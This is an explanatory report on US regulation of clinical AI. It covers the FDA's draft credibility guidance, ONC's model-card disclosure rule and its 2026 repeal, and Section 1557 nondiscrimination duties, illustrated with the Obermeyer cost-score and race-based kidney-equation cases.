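In early January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft does not cover drug discovery, so a company can use a protein model such as ESM3 to find a promising molecule without following it. Later laboratory studies and trials will still test the molecule itself.

One of the FDA's examples is a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to pick out people at low risk, who could go home. The draft takes it through seven steps:

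1. Define the question. Which participants are at low enough risk to do without monitoring in hospital?
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will count. Here the model alone decides, from facts known before the dose.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high, since a mistake could send someone home to die.
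4. Plan how to show that the model is credible, including its training data, the separate data for testing it and the measures of success. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan with it at this stage.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and explain any departure from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The hard part is showing that a rare event is rare enough. Suppose the company applies the model to past participants, and it labels 300 of them low-risk, none of whom had the reaction. Even if the true rate were 1 per cent, a group of 300 would have no cases about 5 per cent of the time. Under the statistical rule of three, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n* after zero events in *n* people. The company can therefore rule out a rate much above 1 in 100. To rule out 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000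 low-risk patients with no reaction, more than many drug trials enrol.

A company that falls short at the seventh step can gather more data or change the model. It can also reduce the model's influence by requiring a blood test and a doctor's agreement as well, or add a safeguard, such as having a nurse visit the participant at home that evening. Otherwise, it can give up this use of the model and keep all participants in hospital.

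This approach requires much less evidence when the stakes are low. If the worst reaction were a mild rash, 300 patients might be plenty. The drawback is that the FDA sets no required accuracy or number of patients, so companies have to find out what will satisfy the reviewers of their particular drug. A fixed number would be easier to plan around but too strict for the rash or too lax for the fatal reaction.

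The FDA does not appear to have finalized the draft by December 2026. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development. These are more general than the seven steps and do not bind companies either. For now, a company with a model like the one in the example has to settle the details with the FDA before its trial begins.

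## What developers had to disclose about predictive tools

In December 2023 ONC, the HHS office that certifies health record software, took a lighter approach to predictive tools than the FDA takes to medical devices. A developer could build almost any prediction into certified software as long as hospital staff could look up who had made it, what data it came from and how well it had performed in tests. ONC called these facts "source attributes", and many people called the set a model card. Developers have had to supply the cards since the start of 2025 and can stop on 28 December 2026.

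### Transparency, explanation and proof

Transparency, as ONC used the word, means that the developer of a predictive score has to tell prospective buyers who built it, whose records they used, and how often it was right at other hospitals. This differs from what computer scientists call explainability, which is the software's ability to show why a particular patient got a particular score. For example, if software gives a patient who is about to go home a 31 per cent chance of being back in hospital within 30 days, it is explainable if it can point to reasons such as three earlier admissions and a new insulin prescription.

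A tool can be well documented without being easy to understand, and vice versa. A developer can thoroughly document a huge neural network and still be unable to explain any single score, while a nurse can add up a ten-item points score by hand without knowing whether anyone ever tested it.

ONC left it to buyers to set a safety standard, compare the evidence for a tool with it and refuse tools that fell short. Users were to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe, and the National Law Review pointed out that ONC set no thresholds for these qualities. A developer could have kept its certificate after reporting an AUC of 0.55, which is barely better than guessing.

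This disclosure protects patients only if someone at the hospital reads the card, understands it and can act on it by refusing to buy the tool or switching it off. The later debate over repeal was largely about whether anyone read the cards.

### Why hospitals need a "voluntary" certificate

Firms may sell health record software without certification. ONC sets the certification criteria, each covering one function, such as checking a new prescription against a patient's allergies. It authorises private bodies to test the products and publishes a list of the products that pass. In June 2025 the list had 707 active certifications, according to ONC.

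The pressure to certify comes from Medicare. Each year a hospital must report to CMS that it uses certified record software. If it cannot, it generally loses three-quarters of that year's increase in Medicare's rates for inpatient care. If rates rise by 3 per cent, such a hospital would get 0.75 per cent, a difference of about $2.25 million for one that earns $100 million a year from Medicare inpatients. Doctors' practices also face payment adjustments. The law firm Mintz, in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reported that the programme covered more than 96 per cent of hospitals and 78 per cent of office-based physicians.

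ONC also added the new decision-support criterion to its definition of a "Base EHR", the minimum set of functions that a provider's certified system must have, so a large vendor could not avoid the requirements by leaving the criterion out. It could still avoid writing cards by offering no predictive tools, because, as Mintz noted, ONC did not require anyone to include them.

### What counted as a predictive tool

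The rule that created the cards is called HTI-1, after its title, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC published it on 9 January 2024. After a correction, it took effect on 11 March 2024, according to ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the decision-support requirements, according to JD Supra's *Special Report*.

ONC called such a tool a "predictive decision support intervention", which it defined as technology that supports decisions using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data" and that produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The law firm DLA Piper stressed in *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) that ONC did not tie this definition to a tool's risk or intended use. Under this wording, the definition covers a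 program that predicts which patients will miss an appointment as well as a sepsis model.

Whether a tool counted as predictive depended on how it was built. For example, two points scores for fall risk might look identical on the screen, but a panel of nurses agreed the points for one, while a statistician fitted the points for the other to data from 50,000 past patients. Only the second was predictive in ONC's sense. The first was an "evidence-based" intervention, for which developers had to disclose a shorter list of facts. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, mentions two other exclusions: simulations whose settings come from the modeller rather than from training data, and unsupervised learning that predicts no unknown value, such as a program that only sorts patients with similar records into groups.

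The FDA classifies products by their intended use, so the two agencies' definitions only partly overlapped. A sepsis alarm inside certified software could be a medical device and also need a disclosure card. A readmission score used to plan follow-up calls needed a card but probably fell outside FDA review.

### The 31 source attributes

HTI-1 arranged the 31 attributes in nine groups. The last column of the table is a sample card for an invented readmission score.

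| Group | Number | What the developer had to give | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer and contact, source of funding, the value produced, the type of output | Example Health Software; own revenue; a probability from 0 to 100 per cent; a prediction |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | Choosing whom to telephone after discharge; adults leaving medical wards; discharge nurses; informs the nurse's choice |
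| Cautioned uses | 2 | Tasks or patients to avoid, known risks and limits | Not for children or for deciding who may go home; less reliable for patients with no earlier visits |
| Development data and inputs | 4 | Whom the training data included, use of demographic and social data, how representative the data were, relevance to the intended setting | 210,000 stays at four city hospitals; uses age and sex but not race; 9 per cent of patients over 85; no rural hospitals |
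| Fairness process | 2 | Approach to fair output, steps against bias | Compared errors by sex and race; dropped missed appointments as an input |
| External validation | 4 | Outside data source, who ran the test, how representative the data were, method | 61,000 past stays at two hospitals in another state; a university team; similar ages, fewer Hispanic patients; scores compared with actual readmissions |
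| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's own data and in outside data, studies of patient outcomes | AUC 0.74 at home and 0.69 outside; outside sensitivity 60 per cent and specificity 75 per cent; sensitivity within two points for men and women in both; no outcome study |
| Monitoring | 4 | How validity and fairness are checked over time, results for both in local data | Yearly checks of both; local results not available |
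| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects faults | Retrained every two years; faults reviewed each quarter |

From this card, a purchasing committee at a rural hospital would learn that the developer had trained the score entirely on city patients. A committee could put the sensitivity and specificity from outside testing into the formula for positive predictive value. It would find that about 21 per cent of alerts would be right at a hospital where 10 per cent of patients come back within 30 days, and about 30 per cent at one where 15 per cent do. The committee would also learn that nobody has shown that the telephone calls keep patients out of hospital.

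The list was weak on external validation, outcome studies and results in local data, because a developer without any evidence could comply by marking the information as unavailable. That disclosure is useful to a buyer who notices it, but a tool nobody had tested elsewhere could still meet the requirement.

Developers had to disclose whether a model used any of nine kinds of personal data: race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and assessments of health status. They did not have to list every clinical input. Epic, for example, could have met the minimum requirement for its first sepsis model without disclosing that the model used doctors' antibiotic orders.

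The cards were not public, and patients and outside researchers had no right to see them. When ONC finalized the rule, Healthcare Dive reported that developers should give access to "a limited set of identified users", which in practice meant staff the hospital chose.

### Vendors' tools and hospitals' tools

The duty to complete the card depended on who supplied the tool. If the record vendor supplied it as part of its certified product, the vendor had to complete the card in plain language and keep it up to date. The same rule applied to another company's model if the vendor had made it part of its product.

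If the hospital built a model itself, or bought one from an independent firm and connected it to the electronic health record, the record vendor only had to provide fields where staff could enter and change the same attributes, and nobody was required to fill them in. ONC's authority came from its certification program, so it could not require disclosures from an independent firm that never sought certification. A nurse could therefore see two readmission scores side by side, one with all its attributes listed and the other with none.

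ONC also required vendors to carry out what it called intervention risk management for the tools they supplied. They had to analyse each tool's risks, including risks to its validity, reliability, fairness, safety, security and privacy, and take steps to reduce them. They also had to have policies for how they acquired and used data. The maker of the sample readmission score might find that the score is falsely low for people who get most of their care elsewhere, because their earlier admissions are missing from the record. It could respond by showing a warning when the record is thin. ONC's final rule required vendors to make a summary of these practices public, which it did not require for the cards. ONC again set no maximum acceptable level of risk.

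### The order's request for user documentation

The cards were the closest thing HHS had to the user documentation that section 8(b)(i)(E) of Biden's order asked its task force to cover. Whether a tool suits a particular hospital depends partly on the uses its developer cautions against, the relevance of its training data, and its results on local data.

ONC had proposed the cards six months before Biden signed the order, and it finished the rule about six weeks after. In the final text, ONC described the requirements as "especially aligned" with the order. It also cited a February 2023 order on racial equity, in which Biden told agencies to root out bias in AI.

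Biden wanted the task force to plan for documentation across health and human services, including the offices that run public benefits. HTI-1 covered only certified health record software, but it bound the developers of that software, which the task force's plan could not do.

### The repeal and its dates

ONC proposed dropping the cards in a rule known as HTI-5, published on 29 December 2025 and open for comment until 27 February 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC kept the repeal of the cards, which is one of the seven revisions.

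GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditor, gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026 and says three amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had put the decision-support changes on the earlier of these dates. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says the card and risk-management duties end on 28 December. Vendors are therefore still formally bound by these duties in early December 2026.

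ONC had already relaxed its enforcement of some of HTI-1. According to Mondaq's *HHS proposes rule to deregulate health IT and advance AI interoperability*, ONC declined to use direct review, its power to investigate a certified product itself, over failures tied solely to HTI-1's deadline of 1 January 2026. The cards were due a year earlier, so this does not show that ONC had stopped enforcing the requirement for them.

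Pennic lists the paragraphs that HTI-5 deletes. They include the ongoing duty to review and update the cards and the whole list of source attributes. Before HTI-1, certified software already had to let users see the citation behind a decision-support tool, its developer, its funding source and its release date. Those requirements were also on the list, so ONC is removing disclosures that were mandatory before Biden's order.

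### Whether anyone read the cards

ONC wrote in its proposal that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, filled in or changed an attribute, or that the cards had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients.

The point about clinicians came from a letter that the EHR Association, which represents health record vendors, sent on 16 April 2025, when the cards were less than four months old. The association may well be right, since few people on a busy ward would stop to read about training data. But its members had an interest in saying so, because they had to write the cards.

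The absence of public evidence is also less significant than it seems, because only selected staff could see the cards in hospitals' private software, and ONC had not asked anyone to publish how often those staff looked at them. The cards had been available for just under a year when the proposal came out.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed the repeal. Some argued that the cards were meant for hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, not the readers ONC had in mind. AHIMA, the association of health information managers, had already described the attributes in its *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* as an aid for organisations evaluating predictive tools. ONC had also expected hospitals to use the attributes when deciding whether to adopt a tool, an assumption it now calls incorrect.

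If the commenters are right, how often people open a card is a poor measure of its value, because one careful reading before a purchase may be enough, and a safety team might not open it again until something went wrong. Their argument explains why clinicians would rarely read the cards, but it doesn't show that committees did, and ONC's remark covered administrators too. The best evidence that the cards are useful would be hospitals that had rejected, adjusted or retested a tool because of what they found in one.

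A 2022 study from before the cards gives some idea of the need for them. Writing in *JAMA Network Open*, Jonathan Lu and colleagues compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with the items that 15 published guidelines recommend reporting. The typical document covered well under half of the items that applied.

In a January 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of American hospitals to find that 65 per cent used predictive models, and that 79 per cent of those had models from their record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61 per cent had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to check. Hospitals with lower margins depended more on the vendor's information, so they had the most to gain from a card, but they may also have had the fewest people able to interpret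 one.

ONC added that the benefits it had predicted had not appeared. In 2023 it had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from sepsis detection alone, because it expected hospitals with better information to choose more sensitive models. Now it could find no research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices. One year is a short trial for a ten-year forecast, but the forecast could easily fail because it required hospitals to read the cards, find a better model, switch to it and then treat patients sooner. Many hospitals did move to Epic's improved sepsis model, but Epic had released it two years before the cards existed, so the switch is weak evidence of the cards' effect.

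### What the cards cost

ONC's second reason was that the cost of compliance discouraged investment and innovation. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, which is the present value of net savings of $108.1 million a year. According to Pennic, ONC counted these savings in perpetuity and discounted them at 7 per cent. The total covers the entire rule, including the 14 deleted criteria, most of which have nothing to do with AI, so the saving from dropping the cards alone must be smaller.

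In its proposal, ONC relied on what developers had told it about how the requirements would affect innovation. Their claim that the requirements would hinder it is plausible for a small company with one product, since writing nine groups of facts and running a risk programme takes staff. It is less persuasive for a vendor like Epic, which needs most of the same information to build and maintain a model. A vendor also writes the disclosure once for all its customers. Without it, the vendor would have to answer each hospital's request for the facts separately.

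Some of the burden came from a requirement that certified software support predictive tools that used any item in a federal list of standard health data, including the type of a patient's telephone number. Developers found this expensive and doubted its value. ONC proposed to cut the list to the data that such tools are likely to use, such as medicines, allergies and clinical notes. It could have made that change and kept the disclosure duty.

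The vendors had a stronger argument about unequal treatment. They had to disclose and manage risks, while technology companies selling similar tools outside the certification programme did not. The EHR Association called this "simply unacceptable". ONC agreed that its legal powers were too limited to treat similar products alike. Congress could extend the duty to those companies, but ONC could equalise treatment by itself only by repealing the duty, which leaves hospitals with less information.

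When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said in a short statement that it was pleased ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but it did not mention the cards.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the final rule, ONC's third reason was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC is right that a disclosure requirement is a poor substitute for safety review. But many predictive tools in health record software are outside the FDA's review, either because Congress exempted them from the device definition or because the agency has chosen not to enforce its requirements for them.

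The FDA advises developers of exempt software to describe its inputs and testing, which recovers part of what was on the cards. But that disclosure helps only if clinicians read it, and this is hard to reconcile with ONC's main reason for abolishing the cards, which was that clinicians do not have the time.

The nondiscrimination rule does not require a software company to give a hospital its test results. The hospital must therefore still check for bias even though its vendor no longer has to supply much of the relevant information.

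### Tools with no federal disclosure duty

| Tool | Under HTI-1 | From 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record vendor's sepsis alarm | Full card and risk management | FDA device requirements |
| Record vendor's readmission score for planning follow-up | Full card and risk management | Probably none |
| Record vendor's prediction of missed appointments | Full card and risk management | None |
| Vendor's tool that recommends the only appropriate drug, which the FDA does not intend to regulate | Full card and risk management | None that the FDA enforces; recommendations only |
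| Independent firm's readmission score, added by the hospital | Empty fields for the hospital to fill in | Probably none |
| Model that the hospital built for its own patients | Empty fields for the hospital to fill in | None, unless it counts as a device |

The main change is in the second, third and fourth rows. Vendors may keep their model cards, since they have already built the screens and customers may expect them. But they no longer have to revise a card when they retrain the model, and an out-of-date card could mislead a hospital more than a missing one.

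Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require updated ones with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that takes whatever comes with its record software has little bargaining power. Small rural hospitals are also the kind most likely to differ from those in the developer's training data.

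## Discrimination by clinical algorithms

Civil rights statutes older than the order prohibit hospitals from discriminating against patients, even if a vendor stops updating its model cards. In section 2(d) of the order, Biden wrote that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". He called for rigorous regulation and for holding both developers and users of AI to standards against unlawful discrimination.

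The related health task was much weaker because section 8(b)(iii) only required HHS to consider ways to help providers obey existing nondiscrimination law. But HHS already had a draft rule, and it released the final version on 26 April 2024, a day before the task was due.

### Treatment, impact and statistical bias

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race or disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, whatever the intent. For example, a clinic that takes bookings only through a smartphone app applies the same rule to everyone but may shut out many older patients.

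Rosenbaum (2026), in *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI*, traces both ideas to the first regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Unequal results alone did not violate those regulations. Federal investigators usually worked through three questions:

1. Does a particular practice cause a substantial disparity between groups?
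2. If so, does the organisation have a substantial and legitimate reason for the practice?
3. If it does, could it achieve the same aim in a way that does less harm?

Statistical bias, by contrast, is a systematic error, such as a measurement that is too high on average. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high in people with darker skin. A model that uses oximeter readings inherits this error. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that among patients whose oximeters showed an acceptable 92 to 96 per cent, blood samples revealed dangerously low oxygen in about 12 per cent of the Black patients and 4 per cent of the white patients.

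*Economics and Equity of Large Language Models* (Nagarajan, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of measurement bias among several biases found in health data. Another is label bias, which arises when a developer trains a model to predict a stand-in for the outcome that matters. Such a model can predict the stand-in accurately for every group and still disadvantage one of them.

### A programme that ranked patients by cost

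The best-known case of label bias in medicine involved software that did not use race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, described it in *Science* in October 2019. Many American hospitals and insurers offer people with complicated illnesses extra nursing, easier appointments and help with their medicines. Because places are limited, the hospitals and insurers use commercial software to score each patient. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration, and family doctors reviewed those above the 55th.

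Obermeyer and colleagues used records from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as white. They compared the chronic illnesses, laboratory results and medical costs of patients with the same score. If the score measured need equally well in both groups, these patients should have been about equally sick, but at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

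The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's costs for the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues thought that poverty, difficulty reaching care and lower trust in doctors probably explained much of the difference.

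Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. Care for one will cost $9,000 next year, and care for the other, who sees doctors less often, will cost $7,200. If the cut-off for extra help is equivalent to $8,000, a perfectly accurate cost model will select only the first patient. More training data would not correct this, because the model already predicts the costs correctly.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

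The researchers then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Neither model used race as an input.

The original results came from one hospital, but the software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. A count of diagnosed conditions misses illnesses that no doctor has recorded, so the study understated the gap if Black patients were less likely to receive a diagnosis.

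### The 2024 rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act extends older civil rights laws to health care. It bars discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that take federal money. The 2024 rule applies this to algorithms in section 92.210, which eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) prints in full. It has three parts:

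- A covered organisation must not discriminate through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- It has a continuing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the six protected traits.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tool's use.

The general prohibition took effect on 5 July 2024. Organisations had 300 more days, until 1 May 2025, to comply with the duties to identify and mitigate. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives the May date for the prohibition as well, but the rule postpones only the two duties.

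The rule covers hospitals, clinics, pharmacies, nursing homes, insurers and state Medicaid programmes that receive money from HHS, as well as HHS itself and the insurance exchanges. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* notes that HHS now counts Medicare Part B payments as federal assistance, so the rule covers more doctors' practices. The rule generally does not cover software companies. It applies to the end users of AI, as Fierce Healthcare reported, so section 92.210 does not fulfil Biden's wish to hold developers accountable.

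The definition of a tool includes any "automated or non-automated" method that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions, so it covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. It is this broad partly because of the Covid-19 pandemic, when states had plans for rationing ventilators. According to the National Law Review, OCR became aware of possible bias in these plans and included algorithms in the August 2022 proposal. In April 2020, OCR closed an inquiry after Alabama withdrew criteria that could have denied ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities.

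The proposal's only sentence on algorithms banned discrimination through their use. OCR added the two duties in the final rule, after receiving more than 85,000 comments on the proposal as a whole. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* summarises a press release in which HHS called the AI provision a key part of its response to Biden's order. HHS had begun the work before the order, though the order may have encouraged it to write a fuller provision.

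"Reasonable efforts" is a flexible standard. In the preamble to the rule, OCR listed four factors that it might consider:

- the organisation's size and resources;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or adapted it;
- whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination, or the organisation had found protected traits among the inputs;
- whether it had a process for evaluating its tools.

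A large hospital with a technology department therefore has to do more than a village clinic. The flexibility makes the rule manageable for small providers, but it also means two organisations could use the same faulty tool and only one would violate the duty.

The rule is more specific about machine translation. If a provider uses software to translate a text, a qualified human translator must check the translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text is technical. A hospital cannot satisfy this requirement by showing that it considered the risk.

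### A kidney equation that uses race

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 2009, many laboratories used the following equation for men with raised creatinine:

function = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The race factor raised the estimate of kidney function for Black patients by about 16 per cent. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 milligrams per decilitre, the equation gives 18.0 if he is not Black and 20.8 if he is. Patients can start accumulating time on the American transplant waiting list when their kidney function is 20 or lower, so of these two men, only the one who is not Black could do so.

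This is disparate treatment in form, because the formula uses race directly. The race factor was added because Black participants in the data used to develop the formula had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. Section 92.210 does not ban every use of race, but it requires a hospital to identify the equation and try to reduce the risk of discrimination. This was easy by 2024, because an American task force had recommended a replacement in 2021 that leaves out race and gives both men 19.1.

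The transplant network prohibited race-based equations in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. By March 2024, waiting time had been restored for more than 14,000 candidates. The medical profession had largely dealt with these equations before the federal duties took effect.

The equation for estimating kidney function remained statistically biased after race was removed. When Lesley Inker and colleagues tested both versions in 2021, the old equation, which included race, overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black patients and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so the gap in error between the two groups grew from 3.2 to 7.5 units. But underestimating kidney function tends to bring Black patients specialist care sooner,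 whereas the old equation's overestimates tended to delay it. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the gap without using race.

The replacement still uses age and sex, so a hospital has to identify it under section 92.210 too. Both inputs have a good medical basis, and modest efforts to mitigate the risk would probably be enough.

### A cost score with no race input

The duties to identify and mitigate seem at first not to apply to software like the program in the Obermeyer study, because a score built only from past medical bills has no input that measures race. If so, the hospital would be subject only to the general prohibition.

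However, real scores usually use age and sex as inputs, as did the program in the study, so the identification duty covers them. The hospital must then make reasonable efforts to reduce "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", and the rule does not limit this to discrimination by age or sex. Read literally, the rule can require a hospital to look for racial discrimination because a score uses age. The hospital could compare how sick Black and white patients with the same score are. If it found a gap, it could ask the vendor for a model that predicts health.

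Nobody intended that gap, so whether it would count as racial discrimination depends on whether Section 1557 covers disparate impact. Under the three-question test, the hospital would have a legitimate reason for using the score, because it has to decide which patients receive scarce nursing. It would struggle with the third question, because Obermeyer and colleagues had shown that a different target did less harm.

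### A tool whose inputs the vendor will not disclose

A vendor may refuse to list a tool's inputs, calling them a trade secret. OCR's preamble advises a hospital to check public sources or ask the developer if it does not know whether a tool uses protected traits but has reason to think it does, or should know that the tool could discriminate. Model cards gave hospitals some of this information for tools in certified health record software, but vendors will soon be free to drop them.

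If the vendor still refuses, the hospital can test the tool without knowing how it works internally, using only the scores and the patients' later outcomes and protected traits. A large hospital could compare sensitivity and false alarms by race, sex and age. A serious difference would be a reason to change how staff use the tool or to stop using it. A large hospital would find it hard to defend doing nothing more after the vendor failed to answer an email.

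A small hospital may not have enough patients to measure how well a tool works for each racial group. Suppose 30 of its Black patients developed the condition in a year and the tool identified 18 of them, a sensitivity of 60 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points, so the hospital could not tell whether the tool worked well. It could look for published studies or pool data with nearby hospitals. Under the first of OCR's factors, its lack of resources would count in its favour, but that would not make its patients safer.

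### The January 2025 letter and enforcement

On 10 January 2025, the same day that HHS released its strategic plan on AI, OCR sent covered organisations a letter about section 92.210. OCR suggested reading medical journals, asking vendors about inputs and consulting registries of AI tools. To reduce risk, a hospital could adopt written policies, train staff, audit a tool's performance in use and ensure that a person could override it. The order had directed HHS to consider such guidance in section 8(b)(iii). Trump revoked the order less than two weeks after the letter was sent.

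OCR cancelled several older guidance documents on 26 January 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Ditches Outdated Civil Rights Docs for Simpler Rules* (2026), and the letter may have been among them. Because the letter only explained the rule, its withdrawal would leave hospitals with less advice but the same obligations.

OCR can investigate a complaint, seek a voluntary settlement and, if that fails, start proceedings to suspend or end an organisation's federal funding. It does not appear to have announced a case under section 92.210. At the end of July 2026, the four most recent entries in HHS's *OCR News Releases & Bulletins* were two settlements over ransomware and two notices about changes to civil rights rules. OCR could be investigating complaints privately. Few patients are likely to complain, however, because they seldom know that an algorithm influenced their care.

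OCR does use Section 1557 in disputes about race that do not involve clinical tools. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions.

### The removal of disparate impact from Title VI

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told the Attorney General to begin removing it from agencies' Title VI regulations and told all agencies to give such cases low priority. The Justice Department amended its own regulations in December 2025 (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, Federal Register), and other departments followed.

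HHS announced its version on 23 July 2026, with immediate effect. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, written for nonprofit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS deleted the ban on criteria or methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, colour or national origin. HHS also deleted recipients' duty to take affirmative action to overcome the effects of their past discrimination, and a provision that let them consider race when reaching groups that a programme had served poorly.

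HHS did not invite public comment first. The Administrative Procedure Act does not require public comment on rules about grants and benefits, and in March 2025 HHS had dropped its 1971 policy of seeking it anyway.

The change matters more because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Only the federal government could enforce them, and HHS has now given up doing so. LeadingAge concludes that people with such claims effectively have no recourse under Title VI.

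### What this leaves of Section 1557

Section 92.210 appears to remain in force in December 2026. HHS's July rule changed only the Title VI regulations, according to LeadingAge, and Section 1557 has its own. HHS still relied on the Section 1557 regulations in October, when ONC cited the federal nondiscrimination rule as one reason model cards were unnecessary.

On 22 October 2025, in a case brought by Tennessee and other states, a court had already vacated another part of the 2024 rule, to the extent that it expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remain in force, so hospitals must still identify tools that use sex as an input.

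The July rule indirectly affects Section 1557. Besides generally banning discrimination, the 2024 rule requires recipients to follow the specific prohibitions in HHS's regulations under four older laws. One of those laws is Title VI, so when HHS deleted the effects test from its Title VI regulations, it also removed the text that Section 1557 incorporated for race.

| Trait | Law whose regulations Section 1557 borrows | Do those regulations still expressly address unintended effects? |
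|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, national origin | Title VI | No, since July 2026 |
| Disability | Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act | Yes |
| Age | Age Discrimination Act | Yes, with broad exceptions |
| Sex | Title IX | Only in places, such as admissions tests |

A cost score that unintentionally disadvantages disabled patients may therefore still break the rule, while one that does the same to Black patients probably does not. Trump's instruction to give disparate-impact cases low priority makes federal action against either score unlikely.

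A lawyer for a Black patient could still argue that Section 1557 covers the score. Under the 2024 rule, the list of specific prohibitions does not limit the general ban, and Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557. But the general ban, like section 92.210, forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, and a court could easily read that as requiring intent. HHS would almost certainly read it that way too, given its present view of the same question under Title VI.

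The narrower definition of discrimination affects the kidney equation much less. A formula that multiplies a result by 1.159 for Black patients treats people differently by race, which the law forbids even under that definition. An administration that wants decisions made without regard to race has, if anything, more reason to object to it.

### The arguments over removal

The legal case for removal, which the Commerce Department made in a parallel rule in the Federal Register (2026), starts with the text of Title VI. The statute does not mention unintentional effects, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Sandoval* that it prohibits only intentional discrimination. Congress has had decades to add disparate impact and has not done so.

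Rosenbaum replies that the statute uses the word "discrimination" without "intentional". She adds that President Lyndon Johnson's administration wrote the first effects rules immediately after Congress passed the law, which makes them good evidence of what Congress meant. Her history is a serious answer to the Justice Department's claim to be restoring Title VI's original meaning. But she goes too far in calling the department's reading a lie, because the Supreme Court had adopted that reading by 2001. In *Sandoval*, the court assumed without deciding that agencies may go further than the statute by regulation.

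HHS also argued, on practical grounds, that an effects test pushes organisations toward racial balancing because they fear an investigation whenever their figures are unequal. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said HHS would not press doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

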